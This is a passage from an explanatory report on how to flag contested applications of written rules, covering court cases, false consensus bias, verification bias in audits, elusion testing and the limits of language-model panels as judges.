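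The method is also less reliable for dissenters. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that models predict a person's answers less accurately the more that person disagrees with everyone else. If a case has only one dissenter, that person's vote is the one the model is most likely to get wrong, so it may predict a unanimous verdict.

### Old disputes and new rules

All these predictors learn from disagreements about particular questions, and what they learn may not apply to a new rule. In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) sort the sources of disagreement into the data, the task and the annotators. A new rule changes the task even if the cases and annotators stay the same.

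Suppose a predictor has learned from the park's records that officials disagree about skateboarders but not about buskers. The town then adopts a second rule, "no commercial activity in the park". Everyone agrees that a child riding a skateboard isn't commercial activity, but officials disagree about a busker with an open guitar case. If the predictor reads only the case, its scores are the same under both rules, so it still ranks every skateboarder as more likely to cause disagreement than any busker. In a test with just these two kinds of case, its AUROC would be 1 under the old rule and 0 under the new one. A predictor that read only the rule's text would have a similar problem, because it would give every case under that rule the same score.

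The predictor could avoid this if some general feature of a text made people disagree about it under any rule. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) looked for such features in texts that people had coded for various studies. Of six features, only length was significantly related to human disagreement, which was higher for longer texts. The authors call their evidence inconclusive but suspect that disagreement depends on where the category boundaries lie in a particular task. For the busker, the relevant boundary is what counts as "commercial", a term that does not appear in the vehicle rule.

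A better predictor would read the rule and the case together and learn from many different rules. The number of rules matters as much as the number of votes. Dong and colleagues collected judgments on 400 combinations of a policy and a case, but these cover only 20 policies. To test whether a predictor works on new rules, researchers would have to train it without any of the judgments about some policies. If they left out random combinations instead, the predictor could learn from the remaining cases what people dispute about each policy, and its score would be weak evidence of how well it handles a policy it had never seen.

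On the day a rule takes effect, there are no votes under it to train a predictor on. An office could start by prompting a language model to estimate what percentage of people would impose a ban, as Ni and colleagues did, and have a panel judge a sample of the first cases. After a few hundred judgments, it could train its own predictor. The panel's cases should include some that the language model predicted would be unanimous, or the new predictor can't learn where those predictions were wrong.

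## Which contested cases look ordinary, and why?

Panels sometimes divide over cases that no warning sign flags as hard. Fuller's memorial truck is an invented example, but courts have decided many real ones. These cases look ordinary for several reasons, and a signal that misses one kind may detect another.

### Plain words and a clashing principle

In 1882 Elmer Palmer, a sixteen-year-old New Yorker, poisoned his grandfather. The grandfather's will left Elmer most of the estate, and Elmer feared his grandfather would change it. The will met every formal requirement, and nothing in the state's statutes on wills disqualified a murderer. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), New York's highest court voted five to two not to let Elmer inherit. The majority accepted that the statutes, taken literally, gave him the property, but relied on the principle that nobody may profit from his own wrong. The dissenters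 argued that the criminal law had already punished Elmer and that the court had no authority to punish him again by changing the will.

A count of vague words would not have helped here, because the judges disagreed about whether a clear rule applies when it rewards a murder. A precedent test with factors such as "signed" and "witnessed" would have matched the will to thousands of valid ones. A novelty score might have done better, since few heirs kill the person they inherit from, but only if the case description mentioned the murder. A probate clerk's form might record only the signatures, the witnesses and the date of death.

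*Smith v. United States* (1993) was a dispute over the meaning of the verb "use". A federal statute lengthens the sentence of anyone who uses a firearm in relation to a drug trafficking offence. A drug dealer had offered to trade his gun for cocaine with a man who turned out to be an undercover police officer (Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani, *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation*, 2011). The dealer didn't brandish the gun or threaten anyone with it. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that he had used it. Justice Antonin Scalia argued in dissent that using a gun ordinarily means using it as a weapon.

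The description of this case mentions a drug dealer, a gun and cocaine, as do descriptions of the most obvious violations, so its embedding would probably be close to theirs. In *Watson v. United States* (2007), the defendant was on the other side of the same kind of trade, receiving a gun in exchange for drugs, and all nine justices agreed that he had not used the gun. A program that compares texts might rate the two cases as almost identical, although only the first divided the court.

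Some apparent conflicts between a rule's words and its purpose may be ambiguities that lawyers have overlooked. Language Log's *Misreading like a lawyer* reproduces the abstract of an article by Jill Anderson, who argues that an important class of disputes arises this way, from verbs such as "intend", "impersonate" and "regard". Suppose a rule penalises anyone who intends to damage a protected tree, and a visitor starts sawing at an oak without knowing that it is protected. In one sense he intends to damage a protected tree, because he intends to damage this one, but in another sense he doesn't, because he doesn't know it is protected.

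Anderson writes that people resolve these double meanings unconsciously in ordinary speech, which may explain why interpreters answer without expressing doubt. A program could search for the verbs as easily as for vague words. But the verbs are common in legal texts, so most of the applications it flagged would probably be settled.

### Two ships named *Peerless*

A contract can look clear until someone learns a fact it doesn't mention. According to Free Systems, the Liverpool merchant William Raffles agreed in 1863 to sell 125 bales of cotton to arrive "ex Peerless from Bombay". *False Consensus Bias in Contract Interpretation* (Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson, 2008) explains that two ships named Peerless sailed from India to England that year, one in October and the other in December. The price of cotton fell between their arrivals, and the buyers refused the cotton from the second ship.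 In *Raffles v. Wichelhaus* (1864), the court accepted their argument that no contract existed, because the two sides had different transactions in mind.

The second ship changes the agreed facts, and so the application. Everyone who reads a file that mentions only one *Peerless* will give the same answer, but anyone can see the problem if the file mentions both. Solan and colleagues consider this kind of ambiguity relatively transparent, because nobody could keep denying that there were two ships. They contrast it with cases in which people know all the facts and still cannot agree on what a word might mean. Solan calls ambiguity that goes undetected "pernicious ambiguity".

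No signal computed from the file could have detected the other ship. Garner notes in *Bryan Garner on Words* that ambiguity about what a phrase refers to often requires evidence about the surrounding circumstances. The rubric for prediction-market contracts could have given a weaker warning, because it checks whether a rule identifies things specifically enough. A ship's name without a departure date would fail that check, but so would many contracts that never caused trouble. Looking up the name in a list of sailings would have been more precise, and nobody would have had to write out rival readings.

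### An unchanged text and new readers

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating against people because of their sex. Clayton County, Georgia, fired Gerald Bostock shortly after he joined a gay softball league. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that firing someone for being gay or transgender violates the statute. The majority reasoned that an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men, but keeps a woman who is attracted to men, treats him worse because of his sex. The dissenters answered that almost nobody in 1964 would have understood the statute that way.

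Justice Brett Kavanaugh pointed out in his dissent that the first ten federal appeals courts to consider whether Title VII covers sexual orientation discrimination had all rejected the claim. All 30 judges on those cases had agreed. The scheme that Zheng and colleagues propose would have put the question in its easiest category, and a predictor trained on the votes would have predicted that judges would agree. A novelty score would also have been low, because employees had brought such claims since the 1970s.

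Thirty identical verdicts may seem to leave little room for dissent. If each judge independently had a probability *q* of dissenting, the chance of seeing no dissent among 30 judges would be

(1 − *q*)³⁰,

which falls below 5% when *q* is above about 9.5%. But appeals judges sit together and read one another's opinions, so their votes are not independent. The calculation also assumes that *q* stays the same. By 2020, six of the nine justices held the view that all 30 judges had rejected.

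The justices disagreed about whether the statute's meaning had changed. The majority claimed to apply the words' ordinary meaning in 1964, which would mean that earlier judges had overlooked its consequences. Another explanation is that attitudes to sexual orientation changed, and judges began to take seriously a reading they would once have dismissed. Either way, the words stayed the same, so a score for the text would have too. An operator who relies on old verdicts could give them less weight as they age, or occasionally put an apparently settled question to a new panel.

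### Different concepts behind the same word

People can agree about the facts and still attach different concepts to a word without noticing. Solan and colleagues describe a study by the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay, who asked 67 people whether characters in short stories had lied. In one story, a man with tickets for a championship game calls in sick. His slight stomach ache then turns out to be food poisoning, so he was ill after all. On a scale from 1 (sure that he did not lie) to 7 (sure that he did), the average answer was 4.61, close to the midpoint. But only 12% of participants could not decide, while 57% said he lied and 31% said he did not.

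The disagreement score that Dong and colleagues use can be split, as entropy can, into indecision within people and differences between them. If *x*ₖ is the judgment of rater *k*, from 0 to 1, and there are ℓ raters, the score for a case is

*d* = (4/ℓ) Σ *x*ₖ(1 − *x*ₖ) + 4*s*²,

where the first term measures indecision and *s*² is the variance of the judgments across raters. If "lied" counts as 1, "did not lie" as 0 and "can't decide" as 0.5, the story scores 0.93. Only 0.12 of this comes from indecision, and the other 0.81 comes from differences between people. A researcher who questioned one participant at random would have had an 88% chance of getting a definite answer.

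In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues looked for hidden differences in what people mean by much more ordinary words. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States and assigned each one of ten animals or ten politicians. A person assigned "finch" answered 36 questions such as "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Each question came up twice, and participants gave the same answer 88% of the time, so they were not choosing at random. They also guessed how many people in 100 would agree with them.

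A statistical model then sorted people with similar answers into groups. It used few groups unless adding more explained the answers much better, after allowing for people's inconsistency. With about 100 people per word, it found 5 to 13 groups for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians. The chance that two random people were in the same group ranged from about 14% to 70% for animals and from 13% to 33% for politicians. In a second experiment, 1,000 people judged whether adjectives applied to the same animals and politicians, and the model found a similar number of groups. Most people agreed that seals are slippery, for instance, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

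Differences like these matter to a rule only if they change a verdict. Two people who disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin will probably both call it a bird. But suppose half of the park's officials think a vehicle is anything with a motor, and the other half think it is anything that carries a person. They agree that a car is a vehicle and a football is not. They could work together for years without noticing that their concepts differ, until someone brings a bicycle and they disagree, with each official perhaps sure of the answer. Asking any one official again would not reveal the disagreement, because that official's concept is stable.

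### Guessing how many people agree

Participants in the study by Marti and colleagues had little idea how much they differed. They typically guessed that about two thirds of people would agree with them, even when hardly anyone did. Their guesses rose only when actual agreement was around 80% or more. Psychologists call the tendency to overestimate how widely others share one's views *false consensus bias*.

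A guess of two thirds need not be foolish. Suppose that a person knows only her own answer, and that beforehand she considered every possible share *p* of people who would give it equally likely. Her own answer is then evidence for the larger shares, and the expected share is

∫*p*² d*p* / ∫*p* d*p* = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The match with the experiment may be a coincidence. But it does show that somebody could reason sensibly from her own opinion and still fail to notice a dispute.

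Solan and colleagues tested false consensus bias on insurance contracts, using two scenarios. In one, workers become ill after inhaling contaminated sand from sandblasting equipment, and participants must decide whether "pollution" caused the harm. In the other, a ski lodge uses dynamite to level some ground, the blast damages a neighbour's house, and they must decide whether "earth movement" caused the damage. The researchers gave one scenario to each of 120 people queueing at a concession stand in a park and 64 judges at a conference. They asked each participant for a verdict and how many others in 100 would agree. The table omits those who could not decide, and the judges' guesses in it are about other judges.

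| Participants and question | Verdict | Share who gave it | Average guess of those who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople, pollution | Yes | 45% | 61% |
| | No | 42% | 63% |
| Laypeople, earth movement | Yes | 40% | 67% |
| | No | 40% | 63% |
| Judges, pollution | Yes | 12% | 70% |
| | No | 61% | 69% |
| Judges, earth movement | Yes | 23% | 71% |
| | No | 71% | 73% |

Laypeople on both sides thought they were in the majority. The judges agreed with one another more than the laypeople did, and those who said the blast was not earth movement guessed their colleagues' views almost exactly. But the judges in the minority made nearly the same guess, so a judge's guess did not show which side that judge was on. Confidence was no better as a warning, since 54 of the 60 laypeople who considered the pollution scenario were at least moderately confident in their answers.

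The study took its scenarios from disputes that had already divided courts, so it was likely to find overestimates. Guessing that two thirds of people agree is too high when they split evenly, but would be too low in a settled case. Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023) tested a wider range of cases in *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*. They wrote 46 sets of three insurance claims and showed some of them to 1,380 people. In each set, they expected most people to accept one claim, most to reject another, and readers to divide over the third. People overestimated agreement on the claims meant to be controversial by about 15 percentage points on average, and slightly underestimated it on some claims where people largely agreed.

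Waldon and colleagues expected people to reject some claims and accept others. Only 72% of the answers to the first kind were "no", whereas 89% of the answers to the second were "yes". In one set, about identity theft, people gave much the same mixture of answers to all three claims. The researchers had chosen these cases as examples of settled ones, but some looked ordinary only to the researchers. They admit that they probably showed some false consensus bias when they wrote the claims.

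Readers may also have disagreed because some wanted the policyholder to win or misunderstood clauses that listed exclusions. The participants were members of the public, so the results do not show that insurance lawyers would disagree.

Waldon and colleagues asked text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, how many English speakers in 100 would accept each claim. When the prompt contained no examples, the model answered 80 or 90 about 98% of the time, so nearly every claim looked close to settled, including contested ones. Newer models may do better.

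A measure of typicality might catch some of these cases. Solan and colleagues argue that agreement declines as a case becomes less like the typical example of a category, and the insurance terms don't usually bring sandblasting or dynamite to mind. The measure could therefore flag both scenarios if it compared them with typical pollution and earth movement. It would be less useful in an office that has handled many unusual cases, because comparing a new case with those would make it look familiar.

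### Preferences and apparent clarity

Interpreters may also find a rule clear because they like the result. In *Ambiguity About Ambiguity*, Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani tested this on nearly 1,000 law students. According to the abstract in Blackman's post *New Article* (2009), the students' answers strongly reflected their policy preferences when they said whether a statute was ambiguous in their own minds, but the researchers did not find this bias when the students said whether ordinary readers would disagree about its meaning.

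This matters for any flag that relies on a reviewer's sense of doubt. A reviewer who wants long sentences for armed drug dealers may find it obvious that the defendant in *Smith* used his gun, while one who wants shorter sentences may find it obvious that he didn't. Neither will flag the case if the office asks whether the statute seems ambiguous, but asking whether other readers would disagree makes them consider people who don't share their preferences.

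In a 2011 study, Farnsworth and colleagues gave more than 1,500 law students statutes and facts from Supreme Court cases, including *Smith*. The students said which outcome they preferred as policy, then interpreted the statute while trying to set that preference aside. Their preferences still influenced both their own readings and their views of what the drafters intended. The influence was weaker when they judged how ordinary readers would understand the text. But asking about other people did not always help, because the students also tended to predict that courts would rule the way the students preferred.

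Asking about ordinary readers also doesn't remove false consensus bias. Solan and colleagues asked their participants about other people, and the participants still overestimated how many would agree with them. The two findings are compatible, because supporters of both sides could make the same overestimate. An office that wants to flag hard cases should probably still prefer the question about other readers, but it should check the answers against a panel's verdicts.

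Law students may be a poor guide to how professionals behave. The Temple Law faculty page *David A. Hoffman* describes an experiment with 253 judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. The judges, like the public, were divided along cultural lines over issues such as climate change and legalising marijuana. But cultural values affected only the public's and the students' answers to statutory interpretation problems. The experiment measured general values, not which side people wanted to win, so it does not contradict the studies of law students. It does suggest that judges are less likely than volunteers to miss hard cases because of their preferences.

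### Was the case hard before anyone disputed it?

Many of these cases looked ordinary until somebody had a reason to contest them. If the price of cotton had held, the buyers might have accepted the later delivery, and neither side would have learned that the other meant a different *Peerless*. Elmer Palmer's aunts went to court because they stood to gain the estate. Traders who argued over whether Zelensky wore a suit had money on the answer. One could conclude that disputes make applications hard, because a person with enough at stake can pay a lawyer to find an argument nobody had seen.

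A case can be hard before anyone disputes it, because hardness depends on which verdicts people would defend if asked. Experiments on insurance contracts support this. Solan and colleagues told half of the laypeople that "yes" would make the insurer pay, and the other half that "yes" would let it avoid paying. In the pollution scenario, 14 of 30 people said "yes" in the first group and 13 of 30 in the second, so both groups divided even though nobody in them had anything to gain. Waldon and colleagues invented their claims, so no litigant had created the disagreement over those either.

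How strongly a disagreement suggests ambiguity also depends on who disagrees. Courts often hold that a contract is not ambiguous merely because the parties disagree about it, since otherwise a lawyer could create ambiguity by coaching a client to disagree. Solan and colleagues accept this reasoning, but argue that disagreement among judges is better evidence of ambiguity than any one judge's confidence.

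American courts have disagreed about whether conflicting rulings on an insurance clause show that it is ambiguous. In 1934 an Ohio court held that a clause is unquestionably ambiguous once courts in many places have reached conflicting conclusions about it. In 1992 a federal appeals court applying Ohio law rejected that argument and found a pollution clause clear. A federal court in Kansas found another pollution clause clear in 2007, though it recognised that courts in other states had found such clauses ambiguous. In that case, a rancher alleged that scrap metal from a dirty delivery truck had got into his cattle feed.

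People who know about earlier disputes can recognize a hard application before a new dispute begins. Insurers know which situations have led to litigation, while most policyholders have never wondered what counts as pollution. Solan and colleagues therefore suggest that insurers who want to exclude unusual situations should describe them prominently in the policy, perhaps with examples. A list of past disputes would help a reviewer in the same way, although the selection effect would distort it.

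*Bostock* is more difficult to classify. In 1980 a panel of federal appeals judges would probably have agreed that Title VII did not cover sexual orientation. Someone who accepts the Supreme Court's reasoning might still say the application was hard then, because a competent reader *could* have defended the other verdict. That standard would make nearly every application hard, since future judges may come to defend almost anything.

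A more useful standard is what competent people would defend when the rule is applied. By that standard, the application was probably settled in 1980 and had become hard by 2017, when a federal appeals court first accepted the claim. Not flagging it in 1980 would have been correct, but an operator who never checked again would have missed the change.

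## How often are hard cases missed, and how can the miss rate be measured?

No published study appears to give a general miss rate for hard applications of written rules. The closest figures come from prediction markets. The best language model that Wen and colleagues tested missed about two thirds of the disputed events, and nearly three quarters of disputes fell outside the 5% of contracts that Mahrous and Di Pietro's model ranked as riskiest. A park office can't assume that either rate applies to its own rules. To measure its own miss rate, it has to examine applications that its flag did not mark.

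### Why published recall figures do not carry over

Recall depends on the threshold, since a flag that marks everything has a recall of 100%. Some summary scores hide this. Wawer and Chudziak report an F1 score of 0.59 for their method of sorting comments into four groups. With precision *P* and recall *R*,

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

so a score of 0.59 fits any recall from 42% to 100%. They did fix their thresholds on a separate set of 200 comments before the test. Researchers who choose a threshold afterwards usually report a better result than the flag would achieve on new cases, because their choice partly fits the accidents of the test set.

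Balancing a test set by removing settled cases doesn't change recall at a fixed threshold, but it can hide how many cases an operator would have to review at that threshold. The model that caught a third of the market disputes also flagged a fifth of the undisputed events. An operator who can't review that many has to raise the threshold, and recall then drops below the published figure.

Recall also depends on which hard cases researchers include in the test set. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether language models can flag bad legal citations. Recall was consistently high on easy examples but only 36.5% to 60.6% on hard examples from court opinions. A model that catches 98% of the easy examples and 50% of the hard ones would have an overall recall of about 88% if four fifths of the test set is easy, but about 60% if four fifths is hard.

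AUROC can vary in the same way. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) tested a cheap commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. One signal was the average entropy of the model's answers to questions about six kinds of toxicity. Its AUROC for identifying the comments that most divided people was 0.75 on 142,658 comments, 0.61 on a subset of 435, and 0.52 on comments from another platform that people had rated for hate speech.

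Labels taken from real disputes leave out hard applications that nobody disputed. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million moderation actions in 24 Reddit communities. They counted a case as disputed if different moderators had taken opposite actions on the same comment, and 13.5% of the actions belonged to such cases. But if only one moderator looked at a comment, the records show no dispute, even if many other moderators would have decided differently.

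The Reddit labels also include plain mistakes. In 87% of the disputed sequences, a bot acted first and a human acted last, usually to restore a comment that the bot had removed. A word filter can wrongly remove a comment even when it is clear that the comment breaks no rule. A flag could therefore have high recall on these labels by predicting the bots' errors, while missing most of the comments that human moderators would disagree about.

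### Verification bias

An office that starts using a flag may collect even worse evidence about it. Medical researchers call this problem *verification bias*, which occurs when people are more likely to check the true state of a case if the test is positive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the standard example, the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA level is above some threshold, so they learn little about how many men below it have cancer.

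Suppose a park office handles 10,000 applications, of which 500 are hard. It flags 1,000 applications, including 300 of the hard ones, so the flag's recall is 60%. The other 200 hard applications are among the 9,000 unflagged ones. Reviewers check every flagged application, but they check an unflagged one only if somebody complains. They receive 90 complaints, 20 of them about hard applications.

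The office's records now contain 320 hard applications, of which the flag marked 300, so its recall appears to be 94%. The records also contain 770 settled applications, of which the flag marked 700, so its false-alarm rate appears to be 91%. The true false-alarm rate is 700 in 9,500, or about 7%. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the same errors in medicine, where doctors who verify only positive results overestimate how many sick patients the test catches and underestimate how many healthy ones it clears.

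Researchers often overlook this bias in their own work. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980. Another review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies.

The bias can also reinforce itself. If the office retrains its flag on its own records and treats every unreviewed application as settled, the 180 hard applications that nobody complained about become examples of easy ones, which trains the next version of the flag to ignore similar cases.

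Statisticians can partly correct for verification bias by giving more weight to the few negative cases that somebody checked. The correction works badly when those cases include few misses, as the title of the PSA paper warns. If the office checks 90 unflagged applications at random, each stands for 100, and the office should expect to find two hard ones. If it finds only one, it will estimate 100 misses and a recall of 75%, and if it finds three, it will estimate 300 misses and a recall of 50%.

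### The elusion test

Researchers can estimate how many hard cases were missed by drawing a large enough random sample of unflagged applications and having several people judge each one independently. Lawyers do something similar in American lawsuits, where each side must hand over the relevant documents it holds and may have millions to search. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) defines *elusion* as the proportion of unreviewed documents that are relevant. An *elusion test* estimates this proportion from a sample.

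Courts sometimes order such tests. In a patent dispute over a portable neck fan, described by Sidley, the two sides disagreed bitterly about whether the email searches had been thorough. According to the court text on FindLaw, the court ordered Deal Genius to sample the emails that its search terms had not matched or that its reviewers had judged irrelevant. The company had to hand over any relevant emails in the sample and disclose how many emails it had set aside.

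In the park example, 200 of the 9,000 unflagged applications are hard, an elusion rate of 2.2%. Those 200 are 40% of all the hard applications, so an auditor has to convert the elusion rate into a number of misses and compare it with the number of hard applications the flag caught. If the office samples 900 unflagged applications and finds 20 hard ones, it can estimate 200 misses and a recall of 60%. Because of sampling error, the 95% range for recall is about 49% to 71%.

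A smaller sample gives a much less precise estimate. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticizes vendors for advertising "a margin of error of ±5% at a 95% confidence level" when they mean a random sample of 385 documents. Nine hard applications in a sample of 385 would put the park's recall between about 43% and 76%.

A flag may have missed hard applications even if a random sample of unflagged applications contains none. e-Discovery Team's *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (2012) explains that such a result only shows, with a chosen level of confidence, that the elusion rate (the share of unflagged applications that are hard) is below some limit. If the true rate is *q*, a random sample of 300 contains no hard applications with probability of about (1 − *q*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 1%. Finding none in a sample of 300 is therefore still consistent with about 90 misses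 among 9,000 unflagged applications. If the flag caught 300 hard applications, its recall could be as low as 77%.

### Mistakes by the people who check

An elusion test examines only the cases that the search or flag left out, so it can't detect errors in the cases people reviewed. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an invented example with five million documents. Reviewers judge 250,000 of them relevant and 750,000 irrelevant, and never see the other four million. A sample suggests that 80,000 of the unseen documents are relevant, so the estimated recall is 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. Rechecking the reviewed documents shows that 25,000 of those judged relevant are not, and 300,000 of those judged irrelevant are. The reviewers therefore correctly identified only 225,000 of 605,000 relevant documents, a recall of 37%.

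A real comparison found a gap of similar size. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that the law firm Redgrave ran two reviews of 45,004 documents from an archive about opioids. One combined software with a team of 24 reviewers. According to ACEDS, the elusion test for that review gave a recall of 100%, because a sample of the documents the software had discarded contained nothing relevant. An expert then judged a random sample of the whole collection without knowing how the review had classified the documents, and put recall at 64%. The team had seen many of the relevant documents that were missed and had wrongly rejected them.

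The ACEDS article's author works for an e-discovery company and has advised plaintiffs who wanted stricter tests. But he cites judges in two large cases, one against Uber, who rejected plans to sample only the unseen documents and instead followed a protocol from an earlier case about the price of chicken. According to ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost in re Broiler Chicken*, that protocol also requires sampling 500 documents that reviewers judged relevant and 500 they judged irrelevant, whether or not the lawyers used software to find them.

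The park office needs the same precaution. A reviewer who thinks the flagged memorial truck is an easy case may close the file, so the audit should include flagged applications that a reviewer dismissed. It should also mix them with unflagged ones, because auditors may look less carefully if they know that every case was supposedly easy.

### How many reviewers, and how much disagreement?

One good lawyer might be able to recognise a relevant document, but recognising a hard application takes several people. How many people judge each application, and how many must dissent for it to count as hard, can change the result of the audit more than the flag does. Suppose 30% of competent people would defend the minority verdict in every hard application, and 2% of answers in every settled one are careless slips. The table shows what different panels would find, on average, if they judged all 9,000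 unflagged applications. The last column assumes that the office has counted the 300 caught applications correctly.

| Panel and definition | Hard ones found (of 200) | Settled ones counted as hard (of 8,800) | Apparent misses | Apparent recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 reviewers, any disagreement | 84 | 345 | 429 | 41% |
| 5 reviewers, any disagreement | 166 | 845 | 1,011 | 23% |
| 5 reviewers, at least 2 on each side | 88 | 34 | 122 | 71% |
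| 15 reviewers, at least 3 on each side | 175 | 27 | 202 | 60% |

With five reviewers, the apparent recall is 23% or 71%, depending only on whether one dissenter is enough to count an application as hard. Fifteen reviewers give almost exactly the right total of hard applications, partly because the 27 settled applications they count as hard nearly cancel out the 25 hard ones they miss. But having 15 people judge a sample of 900 applications takes 13,500 verdicts.

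Language models could give those verdicts cheaply, but they tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated when models are accurate or come from the same developer. A panel of such models might agree on every hard case the flag missed, which would make the measured miss rate zero.

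The definition of disagreement can fix the share of hard cases in advance. Wawer and Chudziak counted the most divisive quarter of comments as hard, so their base rate was 25% however much people disagreed. The score that Dong and colleagues use would also count cases that the rule doesn't address. An office should settle its definition before the audit and publish it with the miss rate.

An operator should also repeat the audit when new kinds of case appear. Besides their dispute model, Mahrous and Di Pietro trained a model to predict whether a contract would attract at least $1,000 in trading. It had an AUROC of 0.94 on contracts from the same period but 0.58 on later ones, 77% of which used forms of question that were absent from its training data. The dispute model held up better over time, but an operator could not have known that without checking.

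### Do two signals catch more than one?

An office that finds too many misses might add a second signal and flag an application if either signal is high. If each signal has a recall of 60% and their misses are independent, both miss a hard application with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the combined recall is 84%.

But some hard applications, such as the memorial truck, may look ordinary to both signals. If 30% of hard applications are invisible to both signals, the combined recall can't exceed 70%. Each signal must then catch six sevenths of the visible ones to reach 60% overall. If their misses are independent within that group, the combined recall is

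0.7 × (1 − (1/7)²) ≈ 0.69.

The second signal adds 9 percentage points instead of 24. A third with the same blind spot would add about one more.

Misses can also be correlated without a completely shared blind spot. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) represents the errors of several language models with a score for each model *j*,

*Z*ⱼ = √ρ *U* + √(1 − ρ) ξⱼ,

where *U* is a random factor that all the models share, ξⱼ is specific to one model, and ρ is the correlation between any two scores. A model makes an error when its score falls below a threshold. If we apply this to the two signals and count a miss as an error, the combined recall is 84% when ρ is 0, about 76% when ρ is 0.5, and about 70% when ρ is 0.8.

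In practice, adding a second signal may not lower the miss rate. *FACTWASH* (2026) describes a program that checks whether an AI model has rewritten hearsay as fact. Its word lists caught only 29% of phrasing not on them. When a language model could also raise alarms, recall reached 93% on examples written to defeat the lists. But on real text, recall did not change, and all three alarms the model added were wrong. The word lists had already caught most of the errors the model could recognise.

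The overlap between two signals can be used to estimate the number of misses without an audit, but the estimate leaves out hard applications that neither signal can detect. Ecologists count fish in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies a related method to document searches. In the park, each signal catches 300 hard applications, and about 257 of these are the same. The simplest version of the method estimates the total as 300 × 300 / 257, or about 350. The actual total is 500, because neither signal can detect the other 150. Finding those requires a random sample of unflagged applications.

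### Choosing a threshold by cost

An operator can also use an audit to estimate the probabilities needed to set a threshold. If a review takes 5 minutes and a miss counts as 100 minutes, as in the earlier example, the threshold for review is a 5% chance that an application is hard. The office groups its 10,000 applications into bands by score and checks a sample from each band to estimate how many are hard.

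| Band, from highest scores to lowest | Applications | Hard | Chance of being hard | Total cost if the office reviews down to here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 200 | 40% | 32,500 minutes |
| 2 | 500 | 100 | 20% | 25,000 minutes |
| 3 | 1,000 | 80 | 8% | 22,000 minutes |
| 4 | 3,000 | 75 | 2.5% | 29,500 minutes |
| 5 | 5,000 | 45 | 0.9% | 50,000 minutes |

The existing flag covers the first two bands. Extending it to the third raises recall from 60% to 76% and gives the lowest total cost. The fourth band isn't worth reviewing because its precision is 2.5%, below the 5% threshold. An operator who looked only at average precision might include it, since the first four bands together have a precision of 9%.

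These figures assume that a reviewer recognises every hard application. If reviewers recognise only 60% of them, a review prevents an average of 60 minutes of later work per hard application, and the threshold rises to 5/60, or about 8.3%, just above the third band's rate. Paying for a second reviewer for the first two bands might then do more good than reviewing the third.

The result also depends on what is penalized. Yadav considers a platform that must leave a comment up, remove it, or send it to a person for review. The penalty is 5 for leaving a toxic comment up, 1 for removing a harmless one, and 0.5 for a review. If a share *p* of raters call the comment toxic, he takes *p* as the probability that it is toxic. The average penalty is then 5*p* for leaving it up and 1 − *p* for removing it, so removal has the lower average penalty once *p* exceeds one sixth.

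A comment that 20% of raters call toxic costs at least 0.8 without a review, so a review saves 0.3. A comment that divides raters evenly costs 0.5 to remove automatically, so a review saves nothing. When 60% call a comment toxic, automatic removal costs less than a review. A platform that minimises these costs would therefore have no reason to review the comments that people disagree about most.

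Yadav's tests showed the same conflict. The signal based on six kinds of toxicity was good at finding disagreement in the main collection but hardly better than random selection at reducing costs. The model's own confidence was worse at finding disagreement, but it reduced costs more than the toxicity signal under 12 of 15 combinations of costs. This was partly because the model's errors in estimating probabilities happened to place its most doubtful comments near the one-sixth threshold.

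A platform that wants people to decide hard applications has to include that aim in the calculation. For example, it could add a penalty of 0.1 for deciding an evenly divided comment without a review. Automatic removal would then have a loss of 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a review, so the review would be worthwhile.

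## What does listing or sampling interpretations add, and what does it cost?

An office whose audit finds too many missed hard cases can ask several language models for a verdict and see whether they differ, ask for the best argument against the verdict it already has, or list the readings of the rule and apply each one. These methods test for hardness more directly than the cheap signals do, but they take between three and about fifty times as many model calls as a single answer, and they can still miss hard cases.

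### Sampling verdicts from a panel

He and colleagues gave five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families the same rule and conversation, asked each whether the chatbot's reply complied, and computed the entropy of the verdicts. The 56 rules came from the principles that Anthropic published for Claude, reworded as requirements such as "minimize overall threats to humanity".

On a sample of 1,000 conversations, 20 of the 56 rules produced at least one dissent more than half the time. For several rules, including one that required a reply to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", the figure was above 85%. These figures are high partly because one dissenter is enough. With two possible verdicts, a panel of five models can produce only three scores: 0 for agreement, 0.72 for a 4–1 split and 0.97 for a 3–2 split. One model's mistake can therefore raise the score of a settled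 application from 0 to 0.72.

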